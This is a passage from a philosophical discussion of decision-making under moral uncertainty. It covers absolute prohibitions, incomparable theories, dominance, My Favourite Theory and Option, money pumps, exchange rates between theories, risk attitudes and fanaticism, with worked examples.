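At the extreme, we can represent a merely ordinal theory by every function that preserves its order, with gaps as large as we like. The rules then forbid almost nothing. Omar may report his colleague, talk to him or say nothing, because each option ranks first on one of his theories and some function makes that theory's gaps large enough for the option to win. The rules forbid an option only if another is better on some theory and at least as good on all the others. *The Hard Problem* suggests that if this seems too permissive, the most likely explanation is that Omar's theories are not merely ordinal. That is plausible for Omar, but it means that the method gives useful advice only to the extent that theories contain the information about gaps that seemed to be missing.

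### Absolute prohibitions

Some theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. A natural way to represent such a theory is to give the forbidden act a choiceworthiness of minus infinity. Consider again the woman who could save her family of four by lying to a murderer at the door. Let p be her credence that lying is absolutely wrong, and let v be the value of lying if it isn't:

EC(lie) = (1 − p) × v + p × (−∞) = −∞

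This holds for any p above zero. If she thinks there is even one chance in a trillion that lying is absolutely wrong, she must let her family die rather than lie, and the same would be true if the lie would save a whole city.

Infinite values also make it impossible to weigh one prohibition against another. Suppose she has a credence of 0.001 in the ban on lying and 0.3 in a theory that absolutely forbids her to abandon her family. Lying and telling the truth both have an expected choiceworthiness of −∞, so the formula treats them as equal, although she thinks one prohibition is 300 times as likely as the other. If the theory about families instead makes saving them infinitely good, the sum for lying includes both +∞ and −∞ and is therefore undefined.

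These problems aren't specific to moral uncertainty. In Pascal's Wager, any positive probability that God exists gives belief infinite expected value, which outweighs every worldly consideration. Even an absolutist who is certain of her theory has the problem, because nearly everything she does carries some risk. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, driving to the shops has infinite expected disvalue because she might kill someone on the way. Staying at home might also get somebody killed, so all her options have the same infinite expected disvalue. She therefore needs some other way to deal with risk even if she has no moral uncertainty.

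A very large finite penalty would make the arithmetic work again, but then saving enough lives would justify the lie, and the theory would no longer be absolutist. A lexical representation keeps the priority without the infinities. It gives each option two numbers and uses the second only to break ties on the first. Here the first number records forbidden acts and the second records lives saved. On the absolutist theory, lying scores (−1, 4) and telling the truth scores (0, 0). Two lies are then worse than one, and a likely prohibition outweighs an unlikely one. But a small credence in absolutism can still decide the choice. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.01 in absolutism and 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which lying scores (0, 4). Lying then averages (−0.01, 4), which ranks below the (0, 0) for telling the truth.

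This result depends on putting lives on the lower level for utilitarianism too. Tarsney agrees with MacAskill's suggestion that lives don't obviously belong on either level, and that the woman may have to divide her credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one for each level. Suppose that on the upper level a life counts for as much as a lie. If her credence in the upper version is r, lying has a first number of 4r − 0.01, so she should lie if r is more than 0.25 per cent. The absolutist theory then no longer rules out lying by itself, at least until she considers whether its ban belongs on a third level above the other two.

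Absolutists can also answer the problem by extending their treatment of factual uncertainty to moral uncertainty. Tarsney describes David, who believes that an absolute prohibition applies only when an act is more likely than not to violate it. David could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but he isn't sure whether Thomas is a murderer or an innocent man who has become a danger to others. He is also unsure whether it would be wrong to kill Thomas if he is innocent. David can apply his threshold to both doubts at once. If he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Thomas is innocent and, independently, a 60 per cent chance that killing the innocent would be wrong here, the probability that he would violate a prohibition is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. He may therefore kill Thomas, even though he thinks that Thomas is probably innocent and that killing an innocent threat is probably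 wrong. With this threshold, a tiny credence in an absolute prohibition is not enough to rule out an act. But the threshold would also allow David to take a 49 per cent chance of killing an innocent man, which many absolutists would find shocking.

A lower threshold would reassure them, but a threshold at any height prevents a theory from having an interval scale. Riedener considers a view on which taking more than a 1 per cent risk of killing someone for a minor pleasure violates her rights, and violating rights is always worse than not doing so. On this view, a 1 per cent risk of killing Juliette is better than a 1 per cent risk of killing both Lenardo and Valerine, which is better than killing Juliette for certain. The continuity axiom requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the one in between. But any mixture that gives the certain killing some chance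 raises Juliette's risk above 1 per cent and violates her rights, so it is worse than the risk to Lenardo and Valerine.

Riedener thinks we can rescue the axiom by treating "Juliette dies and her rights were violated" as a different outcome from "Juliette dies by accident" if the theory is about which outcomes are good, but not if its only job is to guide action. The mixture would have to be a gamble in which her rights are violated if things turn out one way and not if they turn out another. But in this theory, whether an act violates her rights depends on the risk she is exposed to, which is the same however things turn out. Nobody could face the gamble, so a guide to action has no reason to rank it. We could invent a ranking for impossible gambles. It would make no difference to someone who was certain of the theory, but for someone in doubt it would determine how far the risk to Lenardo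 and Valerine lies from the certain killing, and so how much the theory counts relative to its rivals.

### Can one theory spoil the whole calculation?

Most people have some credence in theories of several kinds, and MacAskill worries that incomparability in one of them could spread to everything. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, an agent has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a theory on which different people's welfare cannot be compared. On that second theory, one option is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The agent can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing. On utilitarianism, saving the lives is worth 1,000,000 and preventing the headache is worth 1.

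The other theory doesn't rank saving the lives against preventing the headache, so its set includes functions with any numbers for the two. One function assigns a trillion to preventing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. The expected choiceworthiness of preventing the headache is then about 100 million, against about 1 million for saving the lives. On other functions, saving the lives has much the higher expected choiceworthiness. Since the functions rank the options differently, neither option is better, and a credence of one in ten thousand in this theory is enough to keep the theory she is almost certain of from settling the choice.

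MacAskill and colleagues reply that we should not treat functions from a theory with so much incomparability as comparable with utilitarianism. They would instead give each function the same variance as utilitarianism. The function least favourable to saving lives then assigns 1 to the headache and almost 0 to the other two options, while utilitarianism, on the same scale, assigns 1 to the lives and almost 0 to the rest. Saving the lives scores about 0.9999, against about 0.0001 for the headache. This works because fixing a function's variance stops it from growing without limit. The drawback is that the verdict again depends on which options are on the list, as Nora's did when the second kitchen closed.

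Tarsney raised a further objection to MacAskill and colleagues. Suppose that on one theory only pleasure has value, while on another both pleasure and beauty have value but can't be compared with each other. The theories surely agree about pleasure, so it seems wrong to treat them as having nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues are not fully convinced by the objection, but they suggest that we could treat pleasure and beauty as two separate scales within the second theory and equalise their variances too. That would preserve the agreement about pleasure, but it would also mean inventing an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, when on the second theory there is none.

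Tarsney argues that the spreading has little to do with moral doubt. The woman who cannot weigh her duty to her country against her duty to a sick relative may be sure of her moral theory. But if she sees a tiny chance that her choice of investments will bring the two duties into conflict, she has the same trouble calculating an expected value. Doubt about facts can make options incomparable even when only money is at stake. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n pounds if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability of 1/2ⁿ gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, and the total depends on the order in which we add the terms. Since no order is the correct one, the game has no expected value.

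Tarsney would keep the comparisons that work, such as Clara's between the clinic and the park. He calls a group of theories whose stakes we can compare with one another a comparability class. This is persuasive, but it does not tell Clara what to do if she also has some credence in Kant's theory and it conflicts with the result of those comparisons.

### Theories of different shapes

Tarsney starts by noting that moral theories can differ greatly in structure. Some have interval scales, while others only rank options. Some allow infinite values, or have several levels or several incomparable dimensions. An extreme libertarian theory might consist only of a list of forbidden acts and treat everything else as equally choiceworthy. This variety makes moral uncertainty harder to handle than ordinary doubt about facts, where a person usually judges all the outcomes by the same standards, whatever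 structure those have.

Giving the simpler theories extra structure, as the Borda rule does, misdescribes them. We could instead reduce every theory to what Tarsney thinks they all share, a division of options into permissible and impermissible, and choose the option most likely to be permissible, but this loses too much information. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.51 that only pleasure matters and 0.49 that beauty matters as well. She can produce either 100 units of pleasure, or 99 units of pleasure and 1,000 of beauty. She would have to choose the first option, giving up 1,000 units of beauty for one more unit of pleasure.

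Tarsney therefore proposes to work in stages. In his example, Dorothy is on a rooftop with a bazooka. Eustice, an innocent driver whose brakes have failed, is about to run over five people in an alley, and his truck is full of priceless art. She can save the five only by blowing up the truck and killing him. She takes four theories seriously.

| | Credence | Kill Eustice | Do not kill |
|---|---|---|---|
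| Only pleasure matters | 0.3 | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty matter | 0.3 | −230 | −100 |
| One must kill an innocent threat to save more people | 0.25 | permissible | impermissible |
| One must not kill an innocent threat | 0.15 | impermissible | permissible |

The theories about pleasure and beauty have a common scale, so Dorothy averages them first. Killing Eustice scores 0.3 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−230), or −78, and sparing him scores −60, so killing him is worse on the two theories combined. She then treats them as a single theory with a credence of 0.6, reduces its verdict to permissible or impermissible, and compares it with the others. Sparing Eustice gets 0.75 of her credence and killing him gets 0.25. If she had counted the four theories separately, killing him would have won by 0.55 to 0.45, because the huge loss of art would have counted for no more than a small one.

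MacAskill once accepted a procedure of this kind but gave it up because it has the fault that he and his colleagues found in the rule for Jane. Suppose a man is deciding whether to keep a promise. He has a credence of 0.3 in a theory on which keeping it is better by 10, and 0.21 in a comparable theory on which breaking it is better by 10. The remaining 0.49 is in a theory that only ranks options and puts breaking it first. The two comparable theories together favour keeping the promise, by 3 to 2.1, and they outvote the third by 0.51 to 0.49. Now he finds a serious flaw in the comparable theory that favours breaking the promise, and his credence in it falls to 0.01. If he divides the lost credence between the other two theories in proportion to his credence in each, his credence in the ranking theory rises to about 0.61. That theory now outvotes the other two, so under this procedure he should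 break the promise, even though his new evidence counted against a theory that favoured breaking it.

Tarsney thinks this is less bad than inventing gaps for some theories or ignoring gaps in others. His case is strongest for absolute prohibitions, which we can't turn into ordinary numbers without changing what they forbid. It is weaker for theories that seem only to rank options. If a theory deserves no credence when it can't count a bombed school as much worse than a missing dollar, then most of these theories probably have rough gaps that we could use. An agent who leaves them to a final vote loses that information.

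## Do rules that avoid comparisons hold up over a series of choices?

Some choices, such as Jane's choice of the risotto over the foie gras, need neither a vote nor an exchange rate. The principle of dominance settles them. If option A is better than option B on some of the theories an agent takes seriously, and equally good on all the rest, she should choose A.

Jane's case is unusually simple because she would enjoy both dishes equally. A man who prefers steak has some reason to order it if animals don't count morally, so steak is better on one of his theories and dominance gives him no advice. Dominance would apply if we considered only moral reasons and ignored his tastes. But Tarsney points out that most people should take seriously the view that other reasons sometimes override moral ones, and on that view his tastes may still matter.

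Tarsney finds dominance more useful in decisions about charity. A billionaire gives $1 million a year to the local art museum, and a friend suggests that she spend it on life-saving health care in poor countries instead. She is unsure whether she must switch or whether switching would merely be generous. But she can't see how switching would be worse overall, so Tarsney concludes that she should switch. The argument no longer works once giving puts a donor's other duties at risk, for example if he moves his family into a hovel so that he can give more.

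The principle may also help against nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Jacob Ross imagined being 99 per cent sure of nihilism and 1 per cent sure of a theory on which he should steer a runaway trolley to the left. He argued that he should steer left, because he has no reason to steer right if nihilism is true. MacAskill objected that options are not *equally* good on nihilism either, and that a looser principle, which favours A over B if A is better on some theory and B is better on none, can produce a cycle. Suppose O is better than P on one theory, P is better than Q on another, and Q is better than O on a third, while on each theory the remaining option is incomparable with the other two. The looser principle then favours O over P, P over Q and Q over O.

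Tarsney's repair uses John Broome's definition of equally good options: neither is better than the other, and anything better than one is also better than the other, and likewise for anything worse. If nothing is better than anything else, all options trivially count as equally good, so Ross should steer left after all. But on the theory that ranks O above P, O and Q do not count as equally good, because Q is not better than P, and so the circle disappears.

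A more basic limit of dominance is that it requires certainty. Suppose the billionaire gives a small credence to egoism, on which she should do whatever benefits her most, and the museum would name a wing after her. Giving to the museum is then better on one of her theories, so dominance no longer applies. Tarsney thinks we can never be certain that one option, A, is at least as good as another, B, so he treats dominance as a shortcut. If B is very unlikely to be better, almost any sensible way of weighing the theories will favour A. This holds only if the stakes are not enormous on a theory that favours B, so even the shortcut requires some idea of how large those stakes are.

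### The likeliest theory

The simplest way to avoid comparing stakes across conflicting theories is to ignore the stakes, as My Favourite Theory does. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this rule in 2014. It matches how many people handle moral doubt, which is to call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. One objection is that the rule ignores the stakes. Gustafsson answers that saying "more is at stake" under one theory than another is itself a comparison across theories, so the objection has no force against someone who thinks such comparisons are arbitrary.

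The simplest version of the rule needs some changes. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, John is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If the rule lets him follow either, it permits him to try to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by not letting an agent switch to the tied theory that he has violated most recently. To satisfy the dominance principle, they also use the second favourite theory to choose between options that the favourite ranks as equally good, then the third if those options are still tied, and so on.

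It is much harder to say what counts as one theory. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. According to her favourite theory, utilitarianism, she should kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, which agree about this case, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, although she has learned nothing that counts against utilitarianism.

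Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two versions as one theory only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who can produce either a large benefit distributed unequally or a slightly smaller one distributed equally. She has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ in how much more benefits matter when they go to people who are worse off. All 98 favour the equal distribution, but her favourite theory is utilitarianism, so on Gustafsson and Torpman's proposal she should choose the unequal one.

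Gustafsson thinks there are two ways to explain why this seems wrong. The 98 versions may belong together, in which case there is a correct way to count theories and his rule can use it. Or perhaps Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but Gustafsson thinks that rule has worse faults than his own. This reply is fair, but his rule still needs that correct way of counting before it can advise anyone like Tracy.

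### The likeliest option

My Favourite Option is Gustafsson and Torpman's name for the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be right. Following it, Tracy would choose the equal distribution, which is 98 per cent likely to be right, however finely she divides her theories. But the rule still doesn't account for the stakes, so Susan could not follow it and split her drug between the human and the chimpanzee.

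The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rule's verdict also depends on how we count options. Suppose Nora's credence of 0.52 in the need theory is split equally between two versions. One puts hungry children first and favours the north kitchen, and the other puts hungry pensioners first and favours the south kitchen. Repairing the organ is then the option most likely to be right, at 0.48 against 0.26 for each kitchen. But if we count both kitchens as a single option, "pay for breakfasts", that option wins by 0.52 to 0.48.

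Another problem arises when an agent makes several choices. Rosa is giving a field to her village, which could use it for a playground, allotments or a meadow. She thinks children's welfare, old people's welfare and keeping land open to everyone are equally likely to be what matters most.

| | Children first (1/3) | Old people first (1/3) | Open land first (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Playground | Allotments | Meadow |
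| Middle | Allotments | Meadow | Playground |
| Worst | Meadow | Playground | Allotments |

If all three uses are available, each is equally likely to be right, so Rosa may choose any of them. But if she has to choose between two, two of the three theories rank the playground above the allotments, two rank the allotments above the meadow, and two rank the meadow above the playground. Her choices between pairs under My Favourite Option therefore form a cycle.

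Someone could profit from this. If Rosa has settled on the playground, she should exchange it for the meadow, and then the meadow for the allotments. She should then pay a small fee, say £100, to exchange the allotments for the playground. She ends up where she started but with £100 less, which is worse on all three theories.

Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is an important part of the case for expected utility theory. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule out circular preferences, and the argument for doing so is that such preferences can lead a person to pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of the theory in this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

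An obvious objection is that Rosa could see the fee coming and refuse the first exchange. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that money pumps show much, and cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed on how people with circular preferences can avoid exploitation. They have a stake in the matter, because the rules they favour for incomparable theories can also go round in circles when applied to one choice at a time. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reply with a pump that works on people who look ahead. We can build one for Rosa from three offers:

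- She can pay £100 now to guarantee the playground.
- If she declines, she can have the allotments for free.
- If she declines those too, she can have either the meadow or the playground for free.

Rosa works backwards. At the last step she would choose the meadow over the playground. Her second choice is therefore between the allotments and the meadow, and she would take the allotments. So her first choice is between the allotments and a playground that costs £100, and she pays for the playground. She pays because she foresees her later choices, although she could have had the playground for nothing by declining twice.

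My Favourite Theory avoids this trap, because a person who follows one theory throughout will make cyclic choices only if that theory's ranking is cyclic. Gustafsson and Torpman counted this as an advantage of their rule, but Gustafsson later found that the rule fails in a different way when the person's favourite theory changes.

### Following the news

Suppose Farah runs a small foundation and has a credence of 0.5 in a theory that gives priority to humans and 0.5 in one that gives priority to animals. A philosopher is about to publish a powerful new argument for one of these theories. Farah thinks it is equally likely to support either one, and she expects it to raise her credence in whichever it supports to 0.6.

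A donor who follows these debates will then offer her a choice. If the argument supports the human theory, he will pay for either a clinic or a river clean-up that would help both people and wildlife. If it supports the animal theory, he will pay for either an animal sanctuary or the same clean-up. We do not assume that a unit on one theory's scale is worth the same as a unit on the other's.

| | Human theory | Animal theory |
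|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 5 | 1 |
| Sanctuary | 1 | 5 |
| River clean-up | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, Farah builds the clinic if the argument supports the human theory and the sanctuary if it supports the animal theory.

To see how good this plan is if the human theory is true, we need the probability that the argument will support that theory, given that it is true. By the definition of conditional probability, this is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.6. The expected values on the human theory are therefore:

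- Follow the news: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4
- Clean up the river either way: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4

The case is symmetrical, so the figures on the animal theory are also 3.4 and 4. Farah can know before the argument appears that following the news is the worse plan whichever theory is true. Following it gains her 1 when the news is right and loses her 3 when it is misleading, and the news is not reliable enough to justify that risk. If the news raised her credence above 0.75, following it would be the better plan.

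The calculation doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories. If we multiplied all the animal theory's numbers by 100, its figures would be 340 and 400, and following the news would still be worse. So even a sceptic about intertheoretic comparisons has to answer Gustafsson's objection. The objection extends dominance from single options to plans, so that an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory she takes seriously.

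Rules that give theories an equal say fail in the same way. Once Farah has read the argument, her theories rank her two options differently. The favoured theory's project, either the clinic or the sanctuary, is more likely to be right than the river. It also wins under the Borda rule (0.2 to −0.2), equal ranges (0.6 to 0.4) and equal variances. Lotteries do a little better, but not well enough. If Farah gave that project a 60 per cent chance and the river a 40 per cent chance, as proportional chances voting would if the delegates struck no deal, the expected value would be 3.64 on each theory.

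Because it may seem contrived for the donor's offer to depend on the philosophical argument, Gustafsson gives a version in which chance determines the offer. The donor tosses a coin to decide whether the alternative to the river will be the clinic or the sanctuary. Each of these alternatives is now worth 7 on the theory that favours it and 1 on the other, and the river is worth 6 on both. If Farah always does what her favourite theory recommends, her expected value is 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5, or 5.3, on each theory. If she always chooses the river, it is 6.

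Looking ahead does not help her, even though she can foresee everything that might happen. Once the offer arrives, she has no later choice to anticipate, and her rule still favours the clinic or the sanctuary. Doubting that a money pump would work on people with foresight is therefore no defence of her rule here.

### Plans made in advance

Farah could instead adopt a plan before the argument appears and stick to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Her credences are equal at that point, so she may follow either theory. The human theory's best plan is to build the clinic if the donor offers it and clean up the river otherwise. The animal theory's best plan is to build the sanctuary if he offers it and clean up the river otherwise. Neither plan has her follow the news in both cases, so she avoids the trap.

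But if she adopts the human theory's plan and the argument then supports the animal theory, she must turn down the sanctuary even though the animal theory is now her favourite. Gustafsson objects that a conscientious person would not ignore new moral evidence. It is also hard to see why her credences before reading the argument should count for more than her credences afterwards.

A related suggestion is to apply the Borda rule or equal ranges to whole plans instead of to her remaining options. The last column gives each plan's score with equal ranges and equal credences.

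| Plan | Human theory | Animal theory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the news | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.33 |
| Clinic if offered, otherwise river | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Sanctuary if offered, otherwise river | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Always river | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

The river cleanup now wins, as it does under the Borda rule. But what Farah should do now depends on offers she can no longer receive. Suppose the argument supports the human theory, and she learns that the donor would never have offered the sanctuary, only the river. The two plans that include the sanctuary disappear, and the other two tie at 0.5. She may now build the clinic, although her credences and the projects she can choose from have not changed.

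Another objection concerns how we calculate a plan's value on a theory. We used the probability of the news *given* that the human theory is true. Some philosophers prefer imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world where the theory is false to the most similar world where it is true. This doesn't change what the new argument supports, so the probability of the news remains 0.5.

This would discredit the principle we used to reject following the news, though following the news would still not be a good plan for Farah, since its value on each theory would fall to 3. Suppose the news would raise her credence in the theory it favours to 0.75. She can then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 2 on that theory and 6 on the other. If the units are comparable, maximising expected choiceworthiness means taking the first option, which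 scores 4 against 3. With imaging, always taking the first option has a value of 3 on each theory and always taking the second has a value of 4, so the principle would also rule out maximising expected choiceworthiness. With conditional probabilities, the values are 4 and 3, and there is no conflict. Gustafsson therefore rejects the version of the principle that uses imaging. He seems right to, because a good argument for a theory is more likely to turn up if the theory is true, and imaging ignores this.

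### Any rate, so long as it stays the same

A fixed exchange rate between the theories would prevent Farah's problem. Let one unit on the animal theory be worth k units on the human theory. After news that supports the human theory, building the clinic instead of cleaning up the river gains 1 on that theory and loses 3 on the other. She should build it only if 0.6 × 1 exceeds 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. By the same reasoning, she should build the sanctuary only if k is above 2. No value of k satisfies both conditions, so she never follows the news in both cases.

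In general, someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness at fixed rates chooses the plan with the highest weighted total across the theories. They therefore never choose a plan that is worse on every theory than another available plan, because its total is lower whatever the rates are. Equal ranges fail because they change the rate with the options. They set k at 1/3 when the donor offers the clinic and at 3 when he offers the sanctuary, so each project looks worthwhile when it is offered. The broad version of equal variances, which covers all possible options, keeps one rate throughout and so avoids the problem, but it needs a measure that is hard to justify.

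This is a serious objection to doing without exchange rates, but it does not show that any rate is correct. If k is 0.1, Farah would accept the clinic and refuse the sanctuary, and if k is 10, she would do the reverse. Both policies satisfy the principle about plans. A sceptic such as Hedden could grant that Farah should act as if some rate held and still deny that any rate is correct. The argument also applies only to theories with interval scales.

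Gustafsson still finds exchange rates arbitrary, but he concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best approach available, because even arbitrary rates make our choices consistent in a way that the other rules do not. Alternatively, he suggests, it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory. That would remove the need for a rate, but Farah would still not know which theory to be certain of.

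## How should risk and extreme stakes be treated when theories disagree?

A fixed exchange rate would help Farah avoid trouble, but her formula would be risk-neutral, treating a certain 50 and an even chance of 100 as equally good. It also sets no limit on how much a very unlikely theory can affect the result. Many people reject both features even when the uncertainty is about facts.

### Caution about value

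Someone who prefers a certain £1 million to a coin toss for £2 million may think that the second million would improve her life less than the first. Greta leads a mountain rescue team and must choose between two routes to ten stranded climbers. The low route guarantees that she reaches four. The high pass gives her a 50% chance of reaching all ten and a 50% chance of reaching nobody. The pass saves five people on average, and the tenth life is worth as much as the first, so Greta can't justify the low route in the same way. If she still takes it, she is averse to risk in value itself and not only in money.

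Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms put no limit on her caution. An agent could satisfy the axioms and still prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

Suppose instead that Greta's doubt is about morality. She has equal credence in two theories. Option A is worth 4 on both, while option B is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second. If she may play safe on the mountain, parity suggests that she may play safe here and choose A. One simple way to be cautious is to average the square roots of the values rather than the values themselves. But the ranking of the options can then depend on where each theory sets its zero point, which makes no difference when the values themselves are averaged.

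| | First theory (0.5) | Second theory (0.5) | Average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.58 |
| A, second theory's zero moved | 4 | 104 | 54 | 6.10 |
| B, second theory's zero moved | 10 | 100 | 55 | 6.58 |

In the last two rows, the second theory's arbitrary zero has moved by 100. B still scores 1 more than A on the ordinary formula, but the top option under the cautious rule changes from A to B. To be cautious across theories, Greta has to know both how their units compare and whether an option worth 4 on one theory is as good as an option worth 4 on the other. She doesn't have this problem on the mountain, because she counts lives on the same scale whether or not the pass is clear.

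A decision-maker may be able to compare the theories' units but not their levels, which gives her a possible reason to be cautious about factual risk but neutral about risk across theories. The opposite combination is harder to defend, though Zanetti's point that most moral doubts lack well-founded probabilities is some reason to take extra care with them.

In 2015 the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen offered a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a wider family of rules for moral doubt. He argued for a more sweeping conclusion, that these rules fail because comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningless. But a rule's verdict may be wrong instead because the agent needs a more cautious rule or a different exchange rate between theories, or because she lacks only a way to compare levels of value. Nissan-Rozen also has to explain away comparisons that seem obvious,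 such as Riedener's between one person's hangnail and the agony of a million mammals. Anyone who accepts such comparisons has reason to try changing the rule before giving up on comparison altogether.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Moral theories can disagree about risk as well as value. Suppose both of Greta's theories count every life equally. The first, in which she has a credence of 0.6, is neutral about risk. On the second, an even chance of saving ten people is only as good as saving two for certain.

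Dietrich and Jabarian (2018), in *Decision Under Normative uncertainty*, observe that the attitude to factual risk in the ordinary formula comes from the theories. Greta's pass scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.8, so she should take the low route. She could instead average the theories' values for each final outcome, then weight each average by the chance of reaching that outcome. The cautious theory's caution would then have no effect, because the two theories agree about the outcomes, and the pass would score 5. The published paper, *Decision under normative uncertainty*, distinguishes ex ante and ex post versions of maximising expected value, which can lead to different decisions.

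The ordinary formula reflects the theories' attitudes to factual risk but not to moral risk. Suppose Greta becomes certain that caution is right but divides her credence equally between two cautious theories, and an option is worth 10 on one and 0 on the other. The formula scores the option at 5, although both theories value an even factual gamble between 10 and 0 at only 2. Dietrich and Jabarian compare four rules, which differ in whether they are neutral about each kind of risk or "impartial", meaning that the theories' attitudes determine how much that risk counts. They give a conditional defence of the rule that is impartial about both kinds, because it respects the agent's beliefs about the right attitude to risk instead of imposing one.

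A theory can require caution with people's lives without implying anything about what to do if the theory itself may be false. Greta could therefore follow such a theory on the mountain without being cautious about moral risk, though that combination would certainly be odd. If she does extend the theory's caution to moral risk, she again needs to compare levels of value across theories.

### One chance in a hundred

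Idris has a council grant that he can spend on a playground or on moving an enormous ants' nest out of the path of a new road. He has a credence of 0.99 that ants do not matter morally, in which case the playground is better by 10. He has a credence of 0.01 that each ant counts as much as a person, in which case moving the nest is better by 10,000.

- In favour of the playground: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- In favour of the nest: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100

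The nest wins by 90.1, although Idris is 99 per cent sure that choosing it would waste money. It would still win at any credence above about one in a thousand. If the nest held a hundred times as many ants and the stakes rose in proportion, a credence of one in a hundred thousand would be enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a rule as fanatical if it favours giving up any certain good, however large, for any chance, however small, of something good enough, and accepting any certain evil to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough. Pascal's Wager is a famous precursor, but it relies on an infinite reward. A closer parallel is Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugger, who has no weapon and promises his victim an astronomical but finite benefit in return for her wallet. She thinks he is almost certainly lying, but if she maximises expected value, she will hand over the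 wallet as long as the promised benefit is large enough.

Idris's problem looks like the mugger case, with a theory in place of the promise. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the moral version is harder in one respect. We can give the mugger's story almost no credence because wanting the wallet is a much better explanation for his telling it. But an amplified version of a theory is just as simple as the original and explains just as much, so only raw intuition counts against it. A person who spreads her credence over amplified versions can easily end up with average stakes that have no limit. If she gives half of it to a version with twice the ordinary stakes, a quarter to one with four times, an eighth to one with eight times and so on, each version adds 1 to the average.

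Baker also rejects the suggestion that we know such theories to be false and can leave them out of the sum. Knowledge requires a margin for error, and someone who dismisses a theory for being amplified a thousand times would also have dismissed one amplified 999.9999 times, even if it were true. This argument is weaker than the first, since it works only if the slightly milder theory could easily have been true. But few people can claim to know that every theory with very high stakes is false. Some of these theories, including absolute bans on killing, have had serious defenders for centuries.

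The moral version may be easier in another respect. A thousand lives have the same value whether or not the mugger is honest, but the figure of 10,000 depends on an exchange rate between moral theories. If Idris divided that figure by 10,000, the playground would win by 9.9 to 0.01. When two theories have nothing in common, it may be unclear whether either has extreme stakes at all. But Idris can't avoid the problem this way, because he has never doubted that people matter. He holds their value constant across his two views and measures the ants against it. He therefore faces the same problem as in the mugger case, except that there is no mugger whose honesty he can doubt.

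### The devil's tickets

MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is not unique to moral uncertainty, and that the best solution for uncertainty about facts will probably be the best one for uncertainty about moral theories too. But every solution for uncertainty about facts has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

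Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, because the final ticket, for 10^50,000 years of life, has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Anyone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first is reckless. Anyone who thinks that at some point no increase in years, however great, could make up for a tiny drop in probability is timid. The remaining possibility is that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. "Better than" would then not be transitive, and someone who held this view could be exploited by the kind of money pump used on Rosa.

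On the usual timid view, the value of lives saved has an upper limit, which has a strange consequence. For some number n, saving n people with some probability is better than saving any number, even billions more, with 99 per cent of that probability. Beckstead and Thomas add that which act is best can depend on events in remote parts of space and time that we can't affect. For instance, if value has a limit, whether a rescue is worth a risk could depend on how many happy people once lived in another galaxy.

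There is also a direct argument for taking the long shot, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a million people have the same illness. One programme is certain to cure one of them, picked at random. Another has a one in a million chance of curing them all, and would leave each person slightly healthier than the first programme would leave its one patient. Each person has a one in a million chance of a cure under either programme, but the second offers a better cure, so it is better for everyone. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain cure and accepting a 999,999 in a million chance of helping nobody.

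Reckless rules are no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that they conflict with plausible dominance principles and favour any chance of an infinite payoff over any guaranteed finite one. With modest further assumptions, these rules also imply that some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. A person who accepted that could pay to avoid learning the result of her gamble, because any result would disappoint her.

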